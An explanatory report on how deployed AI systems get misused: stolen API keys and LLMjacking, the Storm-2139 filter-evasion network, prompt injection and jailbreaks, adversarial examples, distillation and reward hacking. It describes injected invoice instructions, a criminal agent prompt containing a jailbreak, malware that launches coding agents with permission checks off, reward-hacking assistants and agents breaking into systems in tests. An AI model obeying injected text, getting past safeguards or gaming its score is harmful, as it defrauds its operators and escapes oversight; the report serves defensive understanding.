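# Hacking, jailbreaking, adversarial attacks and specification gaming as unintended uses of AI systems

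## What counts as an unintended use of an AI system

AI systems that answer customers, sort job applications, read scans or pay bills can end up doing something their makers did not intend. Outsiders may break into a system, users may persuade a chatbot to ignore its rules, or someone may alter a photograph so that a program misreads it. A system can also score well on its own measure of success while failing at its job, without anyone interfering. People often call most of these cases hacking, but researchers distinguish them because they exploit different parts of a system and a fix for one usually does nothing for the others.

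The usual standard for calling a use unintended is the system's intended purpose, which is what the provider (the organisation that develops the system and supplies it to others) built and offers it for. *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's text, defines the intended purpose as the use that the provider has specified in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. *Article 3* also defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that departs from the stated purpose but may well result from ordinary human behaviour.

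This report covers unintended uses in which a person, or the system's own training, exploits a weak point so that the system works against its purpose. Much off-purpose use is harmless and falls outside this definition. For example, an employee who asks an accounting chatbot for a birthday rhyme isn't exploiting anything. Accidents, such as a model misreading a crumpled receipt, are also excluded because they are faults rather than uses.

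### The parts of a deployed system

A deployed AI system is a trained model in real use, together with the software, accounts, data and tools around it. People often miss the difference between model and system because the two tend to share a brand name. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with ChatGPT, a system in which one of OpenAI's GPT models works alongside a separate content filter. Agents, models that take actions through tools such as a browser or a mail account, have more components around them than a chatbot does. The *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software"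 that gives the model its tools.

An AI system relies on the same kinds of accounts and software as other computer systems, and these fail in the same ways. They include logins, servers, databases and access keys (strings of characters that one program uses to prove its identity to another).

A training process produces a model's behaviour by adjusting a very large set of numbers until the model's outputs on example data are good enough. Nobody writes the behaviour down as rules, and the trained model can respond to patterns that no person would notice. A language model picks up a wide range of abilities from internet text, including some that its developer would rather it lacked, so the developer trains it further to decline certain requests. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, points out that attackers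 can target this extra training and so recover the abilities it was meant to suppress.

A deployed language model receives the provider's standing instructions, the user's request, and any documents, emails or web pages the system fetches, all in a single stream of text. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of the weaknesses of such applications to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions, which lets an attacker put instructions where the system expects data. They compare this to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which a visitor types database commands into a field on a website and the database carries them out.

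The last of these is the objective, the score that developers use to train or grade the system. Any written rule that the system enforces on other people, such as a spending limit, is similar. Both stand in for something harder to measure, and a system or a person can satisfy them without achieving what they stand for.

### One expense assistant, six cases

An invented example shows how the parts can be attacked. A company buys an assistant to handle expense claims. Employees photograph their receipts, suppliers email their invoices, and the assistant checks each document against company policy. It approves or rejects amounts below €100 on its own and writes a recommendation for a manager on anything above that. An access key lets it send payment orders to the company's bank.

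An outsider who steals the access key can send payment orders directly, without tricking the model or getting its approval, even when the model isn't running. This is hacking in the narrow sense of gaining access to accounts, software or files without permission. In a wider sense, hacking covers almost any clever abuse of a machine. Whether tricking a machine legally counts as hacking is a separate question.

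An employee might instead alter the photograph of an €18 receipt, changing the shade of a few pixels so that the model reads €78 while a person still sees €18. The altered photograph is an adversarial example, an input changed on purpose so that a model gives a wrong output. It exploits the trained model, specifically the difference between how the model and a person read digits. Printing a false receipt for €78 is different, because a model that reads €78 has read the receipt correctly, and an honest clerk would also have paid it.

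Suppose the provider has trained the assistant to refuse to invent business reasons for private spending. Another employee keeps rephrasing the request until the assistant writes a convincing description of a family dinner as a client meeting. This is a jailbreak, an input that a user gives a model to get it to do something its developer trained or configured it to refuse. The weakness is again in the trained model, this time in its learned refusals. But the output is not an error in the way the misread €78 was, because the assistant does what the employee wants and does it well.

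In prompt injection, a third party places instructions in content that a model reads while working for someone else. For example, a supplier might hide a line in an invoice telling an AI assistant to treat the bill as already checked. The assistant reads that line along with the prices and cannot reliably tell a fact about the invoice from an order. Many researchers use the term more broadly to include a user's own messages.

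Jailbreaks and prompt injections both use words to make a model misbehave, and people often confuse them. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats, separates them by aim: an injection hijacks the task, while a jailbreak gets past the guardrails to produce content that breaks policy. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) also starts from the attacker's aim, and adds that the adversary in a jailbreak is typically the user, who controls the input directly. Asking who wrote the words is a more reliable test, because aims overlap in practice. An injection that takes over an agent may also make it use its tools unsafely, and *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* describes such combinations as common. If a supplier hides an instruction in an invoice, the supplier is its author whatever the instruction was meant to achieve.

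If the provider grades the assistant on how many claims it closes in an hour and keeps training it to raise that grade, the training favours versions of the model that approve everything, because approving receipts unread is much faster than reading them. The company gets an assistant that scores very well but pays every claim it receives, even though nobody has attacked it. This is reward hacking, in which an AI system satisfies the literal terms of the score its developers train or grade it on but defeats the score's purpose.

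The staff have also found out about the €100 limit. A team dinner costs €180, so the restaurant splits the bill, two colleagues claim €90 each, and no manager sees either claim. Both receipts are genuine, and the assistant reads them accurately and applies the limit as the company wrote it.

The term "specification gaming" is used both for an AI system that games a score, like the assistant that approves everything, and for people who game a rule that an AI system applies to them, like the staff who split their claims. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome", which does not specify who does the gaming. The paper is about AI systems, but it opens with the examples of King Midas, who wished that whatever he touched would turn to gold and found that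 this included his food, and a student who copies a classmate's homework to get the answers right.

Strategic adaptation is a broader term for people changing their data or behaviour to get a better decision from a system that judges them. Much of it is harmless. For example, an employee might start asking restaurants for itemised receipts because the assistant rejects vague ones, which the company welcomes. Adaptation becomes specification gaming only when it defeats the rule's purpose.

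Some of these distinctions disappear if one looks only at the model. Bailey's (2024) Harvard thesis, *Misuse of AI Through Adversarial Attacks*, gives one set of formal definitions that covers adversarial examples, prompt injections and jailbreaks as inputs that make a model act in ways its developers did not intend. These definitions suit anyone who tests models, but they are less helpful to the company, which has to discipline an employee in one case and stop paying a supplier in another.

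### How earlier classifications draw the lines

Several groups have sorted such failures before, and they sorted them by different questions. Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues (2019), in *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, a catalogue by authors from Microsoft and Harvard, divide failures by whether an adversary is present. Vassilev and colleagues cover attacks on machine learning and little else. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, separate harm that a system does from harm that outsiders do to it. None of them discusses an expense assistant, but their definitions would place the six cases roughly like this:

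| Case | Siva Kumar and colleagues | Vassilev and colleagues | Qi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen access key | Intentional; nearest entry is a software exploit | Out of scope: ordinary cybersecurity | Security |
| Altered receipt | Intentional: perturbation attack | Evasion attack | Security |
| Employee's jailbreak | Intentional; nearest entry is "reprogramming" | Misuse enablement | Security, with any resulting harm under safety |
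| Supplier's hidden instruction | Intentional; no entry of its own | Indirect prompt injection | Security |
| Assistant approves everything | Unintentional: reward hacking | Out of scope: no attacker | Safety |
| Split claims | No clear entry | No clear entry | Unclear |

The 2019 catalogue lists eleven intentional failures and six unintended ones. Its most useful column records whether the attacker breaks the traditional rules of access to a computer, and in seven of the eleven intentional failures the attacker does not. Someone who sends in a doctored image, for example, needs no special privileges and queries the system just as a legitimate user would. Siva Kumar and colleagues stressed this because, when they showed machine-learning failures to software developers and lawyers, both groups kept mapping them onto familiar attacks such as data theft. A company that thinks this way will check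 for stolen credentials but miss altered inputs. Microsoft later gave its engineers a threat model to work through before they deploy a machine-learning system. A threat model states who the attacker is, what they can reach and what they want.

The scheme is weakest in its unintended half, which groups reward hacking with fog in camera images and incomplete testing, as if it were bad luck. A model that trains for longer on a bad score can get better at exploiting it. In that respect, reward hacking resembles an attack more than it resembles fog, which does not adapt to the camera.

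Vassilev and colleagues begin with the attacker's goal. Three goals come from older security work: denying other people a service, forcing wrong outputs (a breach of integrity), and extracting private information. For generative AI, which produces text or images, they add a fourth, misuse enablement, in which the attacker tries to get around restrictions that the system's owner has placed on its use. Without this category, it would be hard to say what has gone wrong in a jailbreak, where the user gets exactly the output requested. Vassilev and colleagues also consider what access each attacker needs. The employee with the family dinner only needs to be able to send messages, while the supplier needs control over a document that the assistant will later read.

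The drawback is a narrow scope. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the surrounding platform to ordinary cybersecurity taxonomies, and they exclude flaws such as inaccuracy that appear without an adversary. That still left them more than 11,354 papers posted between 2021 and July 2024 to survey. But real incidents can cross the boundary between taxonomies. If the supplier's hidden line led the assistant to reveal its access key, their taxonomy would cover the start of the case, but an ordinary cybersecurity taxonomy would have to cover the rest.

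They also sort attacks by stage. In a poisoning attack, the adversary tampers with the data from which a model learns. Such attacks fall outside the scope of unintended use because they come before deployment, when there is no system in service to misuse. Some poisoning attacks, however, also involve a deployed system. An attacker can plant a backdoor during training and trigger it years later. Siva Kumar and colleagues cite a street-sign classifier that mistook stop signs for speed limits only when the stop signs had a special sticker on them. They also list Tay, a Microsoft chatbot on Twitter, as a case of poisoning, since Tay learned from its conversations with the public while it was in service.

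Qi and colleagues distinguish safety from security by the direction of harm. Safety work tries to stop a system from harming the world around it, while security work protects the system from hostile outsiders. They classify reward hacking as a safety problem, with the example of a robot that disables its own vision so that it finds no mess to clean. They classify jailbreaks and prompt injection as security problems.

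Safety work usually minimises the average loss over the inputs a system is likely to receive, while security work minimises the maximum loss an adversary can force. If the assistant misreads one receipt in a million and the company files 10,000 a month, the error will happen by accident about once in eight years. But an attacker who knows which receipt causes it can submit that receipt every day. The two aims can also conflict, because training a model to withstand altered inputs often reduces its accuracy on unaltered ones.

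This division clarifies a dispute about jailbreaks. Critics have said that jailbreaks hardly matter because jailbroken chatbots give naive and impractical answers to dangerous questions. Qi and colleagues reply that the guardrail is itself worth protecting, and that its failure is a security failure even when the immediate harm is slight. They are less sure about intent, because casual users sometimes give a system hostile inputs out of curiosity or for fun, as they did with Tay, and neither "adversarial" nor "accidental" describes them well.

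Later authors have kept the terms "safety" and "security" but distinguished them differently. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) use safety for unintended harm and security for deliberate attack. They compare a checksum, a short number that reveals whether noise has garbled a message, with a code that depends on a secret key. An adversary who changes the message can recompute the checksum, but can't recompute the code without the key. Checking that the items on an expense claim add up to the total has the same weakness as a checksum, since it will catch a smudged digit but not a forger who makes the false items add up.

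*The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) draws the line between safety and security differently. In its account, safety is a property of the whole system, including its people and their foreseeable misuse, and the work can stop once risk is at a level society tolerates. Security means defending boundaries set by the owner's policy, and it has no natural stopping point against an adversary who adapts.

The staff who split the claims act on purpose, which points towards security on Lin and colleagues' test. But this is also foreseeable misuse by the people around the system, which *The Conscience Fallacy* assigns to safety. A company with separate security and safety teams could therefore easily find that neither has taken the case.

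AI agents are further changing what counts as an unintended use. CAISI, which is part of NIST, lists among the security risks of agents that an uncompromised model may threaten confidentiality, availability or integrity, and it gives specification gaming as an example. NIST's taxonomy from the year before did not cover failures without an attacker. This is hardly a reversal, since the taxonomy surveys a research literature and the CAISI document is a request for public input on agents. Still, there is a strong practical case for including such failures, because an assistant that can send payments and approves every request may cost a company as much as a thief with the same access. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among respondents that agents bring new security threats and that established cybersecurity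 practice will need adapting.

Microsoft's lists have also changed quickly. *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) sorted agent failures by whether they involved safety or security and by whether the harm was new. Fourteen months later, *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) added seven categories, after a year in which Microsoft's testers attacked deployed agents. One category concerns agents that work by looking at a screen, where a picture that seems innocuous to a person can contain instructions for the agent. Such a picture is close to being both an adversarial example and a prompt injection.

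In the same tests, the failure that Microsoft's testers exploited most consistently was the bypassing of human approval, partly through consent fatigue, the tendency to approve requests with little scrutiny after seeing too many of them. This weak point is the person who approves the requests, rather than the software, model, text or objective. In the expense company, that person is the manager, who has two hundred recommendations to sign at the end of the month.

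## Hacking the accounts and software around a model

Someone who wants to misuse an AI system often doesn't need to do anything to the model. An intruder who gets in through a customer's access key, a server or outside software can use the model at someone else's expense while it works exactly as designed.

In 2026 the security company Symantec ran a decoy server that looked like an unprotected AI service. It received more than 127,000 outside requests from tens of thousands of addresses, according to *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026). Most of the visitors sought access by looking for reachable models, trying stolen keys or probing for configuration files, where developers often leave keys. One decoy can't show how common each kind of attack is across all AI systems.

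### The trade in stolen model access

AI providers usually bill business customers for each token (a word or piece of a word) that the model reads or writes. The customer's program sends an API key with every request to identify the account to charge, so anyone who has the key can run up that account's bill.

Sysdig, a cloud-security company, uses the name LLMjacking for the unauthorised use of cloud-hosted language models through compromised credentials or exposed access points. The name follows "cryptojacking", the mining of cryptocurrency on other people's computers without permission. Researchers published the first documented cases of LLMjacking in mid-2024. By November 2026 the practice had grown enough that Google Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant, the Google business that investigates break-ins for clients, had written a long study of it, *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026).

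Some thieves run programs that search GitHub, a code-sharing site, for keys that programmers have left in published code. Others copy session tokens, which a website gives a browser after login so that the user needn't log in again. A copied token can let the thief in without a password. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that once intruders are inside a company's cloud account, they look for more credentials and give themselves wider permissions. They then start running models. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that in several of the incidents the company had never activated any language-model service, and the intruders switched it on themselves. A company that doesn't use AI can therefore receive a very large bill for it.

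Often one group steals the keys and another profits from the models. Google's researchers saw some groups specialise in breaking in, while others run what the researchers call "LLM Mixers", gateways that pool stolen keys and sell access to the models behind them. Customers get what looks like an ordinary subscription. *LLMJacking raises the stakes in cyber security* (Tredger, 2026) reports that one service offered unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month, while a legitimate plan costs $100 to $250. Google's researchers believe that this service can only make a profit at that price by using stolen keys.

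The victim pays the difference, and the same service passed almost $1 million in model costs to a single company. That is about what 16,000 subscribers would pay in a month at $60 each. The researchers linked the service to an operator who made more than 500,000 model requests in under eight hours, or about 17 a second. In other incidents, charges passed $100,000 in a day. Cryptojacking costs a victim money much more slowly, because a hijacked computer can do only a limited amount of work in an hour, whereas a cloud provider will keep supplying computing power until the account reaches a limit. These sums come from companies that needed Mandiant's help, so they probably describe the worse cases, and the typical loss may be far smaller.

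Some intruders also manage the theft carefully. One kept creating service accounts (accounts that belong to programs rather than people) and deleting them soon after, a method the researchers call "burn and rotate". The intruder also watched the cloud provider's billing page to measure how much the victim was losing.

### The Storm-2139 case

In late July 2024 Microsoft noticed that someone was using API keys belonging to customers of its Azure OpenAI Service to make images that Microsoft's rules forbid. The service sells access to OpenAI's models, including the image generator DALL-E. Microsoft traced the images to a network that it calls Storm-2139 and sued in a federal court in Virginia. Microsoft's *Amended Complaint* (2025) is the most detailed public account of such a network, though it gives only Microsoft's side.

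Microsoft alleges that the group systematically stole keys from several companies, including some in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. It does not know exactly how the group obtained all of them. In *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), Microsoft says members collected exposed credentials from public sources.

The group had two pieces of software. One, called de3u, ran on the user's own computer and offered a simple form for describing an image, so that people who couldn't program could use a stolen key. The other was a relay server. De3u sent the description to the relay, which forwarded it to Microsoft's computers in the format of a genuine customer request, with a stolen key attached. The relay then fetched the image, saved a copy and sent it back to the user. The software could also strip out the hidden data that marked the image as the work of Microsoft's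 service.

A stolen key was not enough to produce forbidden images, because Microsoft's content filters check both the request and the result, and the service rewrites some requests to make them safer. De3u was designed to prevent the rewriting, and it showed users when the filters had rejected a request. Microsoft says this feedback helped the group work out how to get past the filters. The scheme therefore combined hacking with jailbreaking, and the hacking made the jailbreaking less risky for users. Microsoft responds to repeated abuse by warning the account holder and, if necessary, suspending the account, but here the account holder was the company whose key had been stolen.

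Microsoft divides the network into creators, who wrote the tools; providers, who adapted and supplied them, often at several price levels; and users, who made the images. Users produced thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented. But three of the seven users in the complaint apparently made nothing that broke Microsoft's content rules. Microsoft accuses those three only of unauthorized access, so their part of the case involves hacking but not jailbreaking.

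The complaint contains seven claims:

| Legal claim | What Microsoft alleges |
|---|---|
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the US anti-hacking statute | Entering Microsoft's computers without authorisation |
| Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), circumvention | Getting around the controls on access to copyrighted software |
| DMCA, trafficking | Supplying other people with tools for doing so |
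| Lanham Act, on trademarks | Spreading images whose hidden data names Microsoft as their source |
| Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act | Running a joint enterprise through wire fraud and the fraudulent use of access credentials |
| Trespass to chattels, under Virginia law | Interfering with computers that belong to Microsoft and its customers |
| Tortious interference, under Virginia law | Draining accounts that customers held under contract with Microsoft |

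Microsoft's copyright claims are the most inventive. It argues that its filtering software is itself a creative work, and that someone who defeats the filters gains access to parts of that software without permission. If courts accepted this, some ways of getting around a chatbot's rules could break copyright law even if the user has a valid account. Microsoft asks for $200 to $2,500 for each of at least 2,500 acts of circumvention, which comes to $500,000 to $6.25 million, and the same again for trafficking.

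Microsoft filed the suit in December 2024 against ten unnamed people. The court let it seize a website that the group relied on. After the filings became public in January 2025, members of the group posted the personal details of Microsoft's lawyers online, and several suspected members emailed those lawyers to blame one another. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, who appear to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names because of possible criminal investigations, and it dropped its civil claims against one of them for the same reason.

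The seizure disrupted the network, but there is little public record of punishment. *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, Microsoft's list of its actions up to June 2026, mentions seized domains in this case but no arrest or judgment. It does record prison sentences in Egypt for members of a phishing group whose websites Microsoft had seized a month before it sued Storm-2139. Microsoft had already cancelled and replaced the stolen keys by September 2024, but it told the court that the group would probably start again if it got hold of more keys. At least one defendant had also built a version of the relay for Google's cloud.

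### Open servers and poisoned packages

Some intruders don't need a key, because companies that run a model on their own machines sometimes leave the server open to the internet. This happens when the software is open by default or when someone sets up a test in a hurry. One scanner can find many kinds of open server, since most AI tools accept requests in the same format.

Symantec's decoy caught a group trying to use such a server to commit more crimes. According to Markovic, the operators sent the decoy the complete instructions for an AI agent, expecting a working model to carry them out. The agent was supposed to run for up to 100,000 steps without asking a person, searching for new targets, stealing databases and credentials, and installing cryptocurrency miners. The instructions included a jailbreak, part of which was a claim that reading secret keys was ordinary development work.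 Attackers can therefore use a hijacked model to break into other systems while its owner pays for the attack. This agent was meant to act on criminals' orders, unlike the AI agents that have broken into systems on their own initiative during tests.

Gateways are particularly good targets. Many companies put one between their own applications and several AI providers, and because the gateway holds the keys to all of them, a flaw in it can expose every provider account the company uses. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes attacks on exposed installations of LiteLLM, a popular gateway, in which intruders collected credentials and mined cryptocurrency.

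An attacker can also tamper with software before a company installs it. Developers download thousands of free packages from public collections, and their tools often fetch new versions automatically. In August 2025 attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a widely used tool for building JavaScript programs. When developers installed them, the added code searched their computers for access keys and cryptocurrency wallets and uploaded what it found to public pages on GitHub. If a developer had an AI coding agent installed, the code also started the agent with its permission checks turned off and told it to look for sensitive files.

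### Stealing a model's weights

The most valuable file in an AI system is usually the one that holds the weights, the numbers that the developer adjusts in training. A stolen access key works only until the owner cancels it, but a thief who has the weights can run the model on other machines without paying the provider or facing its content filters and monitoring. The thief can also train the model further to remove its refusals.

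The best-known loss of model weights happened without a break-in. In February 2023 Meta began giving approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA language model, and about a week later someone posted them for download on the forum 4chan. Meta could ask websites to take copies down, but it had no way to disable copies people had already made.

The size of a large model's weights gives its owner some protection against theft. The weights can fill hundreds of gigabytes, while an Azure API key is 52 characters long and fits in a message. A company can limit how much data leaves the machines that store the weights and watch for unusually large transfers. These measures help less against an employee or partner who is allowed to have the weights.

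### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can reproduce much of what a model does without access to its weights, by sending it millions of questions and training another model on the answers. This is called distillation. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, but distilling someone else's model against the owner's terms is controversial.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which one busy customer could easily reach. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation. According to Just Security, OpenAI also complained to a committee of the US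 House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions.

In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) took up the accusation in a joint advisory on distillation, naming Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies Anthropic had accused. They describe a grey market of relays called "transfer stations", which hide where a request comes from, and premium subscriptions shared by whole teams of developers. They say the companies also spread their requests over several providers and switch routes automatically when one blocks them. American AI companies compete with the firms they accuse, and hold much of the evidence in their own logs. Government backing strengthens the case, but outsiders still can't easily check how much copied answers contributed to any particular Chinese model.

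This kind of copying doesn't always involve hacking in the narrow sense. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026) describes an operation to extract the reasoning a model works through before it answers, which OpenAI normally withholds from users. The operators manipulated their exchanges with the model until it reproduced the hidden reasoning, without breaking any encryption or getting into a database. Other campaigns may have involved ordinary theft. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a short second-hand summary, mentions stolen credit cards and illegally obtained API keys.

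Distillers don't have to break in to copy a model, so stronger security doesn't solve the problem. Providers have instead tried to make their models' answers less useful for copying. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. These safeguards restrict access to Claude's reasoning, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). However, Anthropic can only count the copying it detects, and answers remain useful as training material even without the reasoning behind them.

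### Defences and their limits

The defences against stolen keys, such as short-lived credentials, are mostly ones that companies should already use for other cloud services. A key that expires after a day is useless to someone who finds it in old code a month later. But a one-day limit would not have prevented the half-million requests that Google's researchers described, because those took less than eight hours. An intruder with enough permissions can also issue new credentials, as the "burn and rotate" attacker did.

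A spending cap limits the loss however the intruder got in. At $100,000 a day, a theft that starts on Friday evening costs about $250,000 by Monday morning, and a cap can stop it within the first hour. But cloud customers get alerts about unusual spending only if they have set them up, and Tredger reports that large organisations struggle to keep reviewing their bills and caps. Often the finance department sees the bill but the security team doesn't. A tight cap can also cut off a company's own service on a busy day, which gives managers a reason to set it too high. Companies can reduce that problem by restricting each key to one model and a fixed amount of use, and by treating any unexpected activation of an AI service as a serious break-in.

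Multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity such as a code or a physical security key, protects people when they log in, but an API key usually works without a second proof because the program using it has no phone to check. In its complaint, Microsoft says it advises customers to use its identity service instead of keys for important systems, but acknowledges that keys are the default for most Azure services. Checks on new customers also do little to stop transfer stations, because a real customer can pass every check and then resell the access.

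Patches close known flaws in gateways and servers, but they don't help when the intruder has a valid key or the owner has left the server open. A company that installs every new version immediately closes known flaws fastest, but it would also have installed the malicious release of Nx. Waiting a few days gives other people time to notice a bad release, though any flaws the new version fixes stay open in the meantime.

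Separating systems limits what an intruder can reach. The expense company from the earlier example could keep its bank key on a separate server that pays only approved claims and refuses anything above €100 without a manager's signature. Someone who broke into the assistant then couldn't empty the account with one payment order, but they could still approve false €99 claims repeatedly until somebody checked the totals.

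## Adversarial attacks with inputs built to cause a wrong output

The employee who alters the €18 receipt attacks the trained model itself, using only the ordinary upload page. Altered inputs like this are called adversarial examples, and Vassilev and colleagues date their use against spam filters to 2004. In 2013 two research groups independently found an effective way to build them for neural networks, the layered models behind most current AI systems. Some of the changes to images were too small for a person to see.

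### Why a small change is enough

A linear classifier, one of the simplest kinds of model, shows how small changes to an input can add up to a wrong output. It multiplies each number in the input (a feature, such as the brightness of one pixel) by a weight and adds the results to get a score. The sign of the score determines which of two answers it gives. Suppose there are 1,000 features, every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1, and an image scores 0.6. An attacker can change each feature by up to 0.01. Lowering a feature that has a weight of 0.1 by this amount reduces the score by 0.001, and so does raising a feature that has a weight of −0.1. Changing all 1,000 features this way reduces the score by 1.0, from 0.6 to −0.4, which flips the answer.

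Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If a coin toss decides whether each feature goes up or down, the score typically moves by 0.001 × √1,000, or about 0.03. Changing the answer would take a movement about 19 times as large, which practically never happens by chance. A model can therefore classify grainy photographs correctly and still misclassify a carefully altered one. The difference grows with the size of the input, because the effect of chosen changes rises in proportion to the number of features, while the effect of random changes rises only with its square root. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, so chosen changes can move the score almost 400 times as far as random ones typically do.

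Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed this as the main reason why neural networks are vulnerable. In their notation, changing each of n features by ε moves the score by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. A neural network has no single list of weights to read off, so the attacker works from the loss L, a number that measures how far the model's output is from the correct answer y. The attacker looks for the altered input x′ that makes the loss as large as possible while every feature stays within ε of the original x:

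maximise L(x′, y) subject to |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every feature i

The fast gradient sign method gives an approximate solution in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

For each feature, the gradient ∇L gives the direction in which a small change would raise the loss, and how steeply. The method moves every feature by the full ε in that direction, regardless of steepness. It needs only one gradient calculation per image, and software for training neural networks already does calculations of this kind.

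For a linear model, this single step is the best possible attack. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to raise the error rate of a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%. Their ε was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is easy to see but leaves the digits readable. With the same ε, a neural network for handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Photographs can need a much smaller ε. GoogLeNet, an image classifier, misclassified one photograph altered with an ε of 0.007, about the smallest step in brightness that an ordinary image file can record.

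In later attacks, the attacker takes many small steps instead of one. After each step, the attacker recalculates the gradient and pulls back any feature that has moved further than ε from its original value. This usually finds a more damaging change, because a neural network's gradient changes as the input changes.

That variation is also a problem for the linear explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested whether networks behave almost linearly close to an input. It found that they bend more in the direction of the attack than in random directions, which contradicts the assumption. Thousands of tiny changes can still add up, but that can't be the full explanation for real networks. Vassilev and colleagues mention another possibility, that models rely on patterns that help predict the right answer but don't match what people perceive. If so, a model that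 stops using those patterns will probably lose some accuracy.

### What the attacker needs to know

Calculating a gradient exactly requires full knowledge of the model, including its weights. Security researchers call an attack that uses this knowledge a white-box attack. Anyone can get this knowledge if the developer publishes the weights, and developers use white-box attacks to test their own systems against the worst case.

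An attacker who can only send inputs and look at the answers has to estimate the gradient or do without it. If the system returns a confidence score, the attacker can make many small changes to the input and use the changes in the score to work out a useful direction. If it returns only a final answer, the attacker can start from an image that the model already gets wrong and gradually move it towards the genuine one, staying just on the wrong side of the boundary between the two answers. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. A program can easily send that many, but somebody would notice if the employee submitted several hundred nearly identical receipts. The employee would do better to practise on another copy of the assistant, if the provider sells one.

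A third route is transfer, in which the attacker trains a substitute model, uses full knowledge of it to build an adversarial example, and sends that example to the real target. This often works because models trained for the same task tend to have similar boundaries between answers, so keeping a model secret is only a partial defence. Goodfellow and colleagues altered digits to fool one network, and a second network got 40.9% of them wrong. Researchers have also used a substitute model to get past a commercial email filter from Proofpoint. Some changes are universal, meaning that one fixed pattern causes errors when added to most images, and such patterns can also transfer between different network designs.

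The same methods work on sound. Security researchers Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner altered recordings very slightly so that a speech recogniser transcribed them as any sentence they chose. Attackers are more limited with other kinds of data. Malicious software must still run after it is altered, and a word can't be changed by a tiny amount the way a sound recording can. Attackers do, however, use related search methods to find text that gets past a language model's refusals.

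### Signs, stickers and glasses

A very fine change to an image rarely survives being printed and photographed. The printer shifts the colours, and the camera captures the result from a different distance and in different light. An attacker in the physical world therefore needs a change that works under many conditions. One method, expectation over transformation, simulates a range of viewpoints and searches for the change that works best on average across them.

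A physical adversarial input is usually easy to see, so the attacker disguises it. Vassilev and colleagues describe printed eyeglass frames that let the wearer evade a face recognition system or pass as somebody else. In another experiment, researchers made a classifier misread road signs by putting black and white stickers on them. A passer-by might take such stickers for graffiti. Unlike the sticker in the earlier backdoor example, these stickers work on a model that nobody has tampered with.

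Stickers are one form of adversarial patch, a small area in which the attacker can change the pixels by any amount. Patches are harder to use against an object detector, which has to find a road sign in a street scene before identifying it. A detector examines many overlapping boxes of different sizes, and the attacker must fool it in several of them at once. A moving car also gets many views of the same sign as it approaches. An attacker has to visit road signs one at a time, but can send an altered receipt to every company that uses the same AI assistant.

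### Beating superhuman Go programs

Image classifiers make some mistakes even when nobody attacks them, so more capable systems might be harder to fool. Go, a board game in which players surround territory and capture stones, is a good test of this because the best Go programs are much stronger than any human.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an adversary program by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo and learn only from its own moves. The adversary could run any position through KataGo's neural network and see the output, but it had no access to the weights. During games, it could make only legal moves.

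The first adversary won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without looking ahead. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules. Training it took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. After Wang and colleagues added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, this adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

The researchers repeated the attack on the protected version of KataGo and produced a different adversary, which led KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo often estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until just before the capture. The adversary won 97.3% of games when KataGo explored 4,096 positions before each move, far more than it needs to beat the best humans. Even when KataGo explored ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour per move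 on good home hardware, the adversary won 72% of 50 games.

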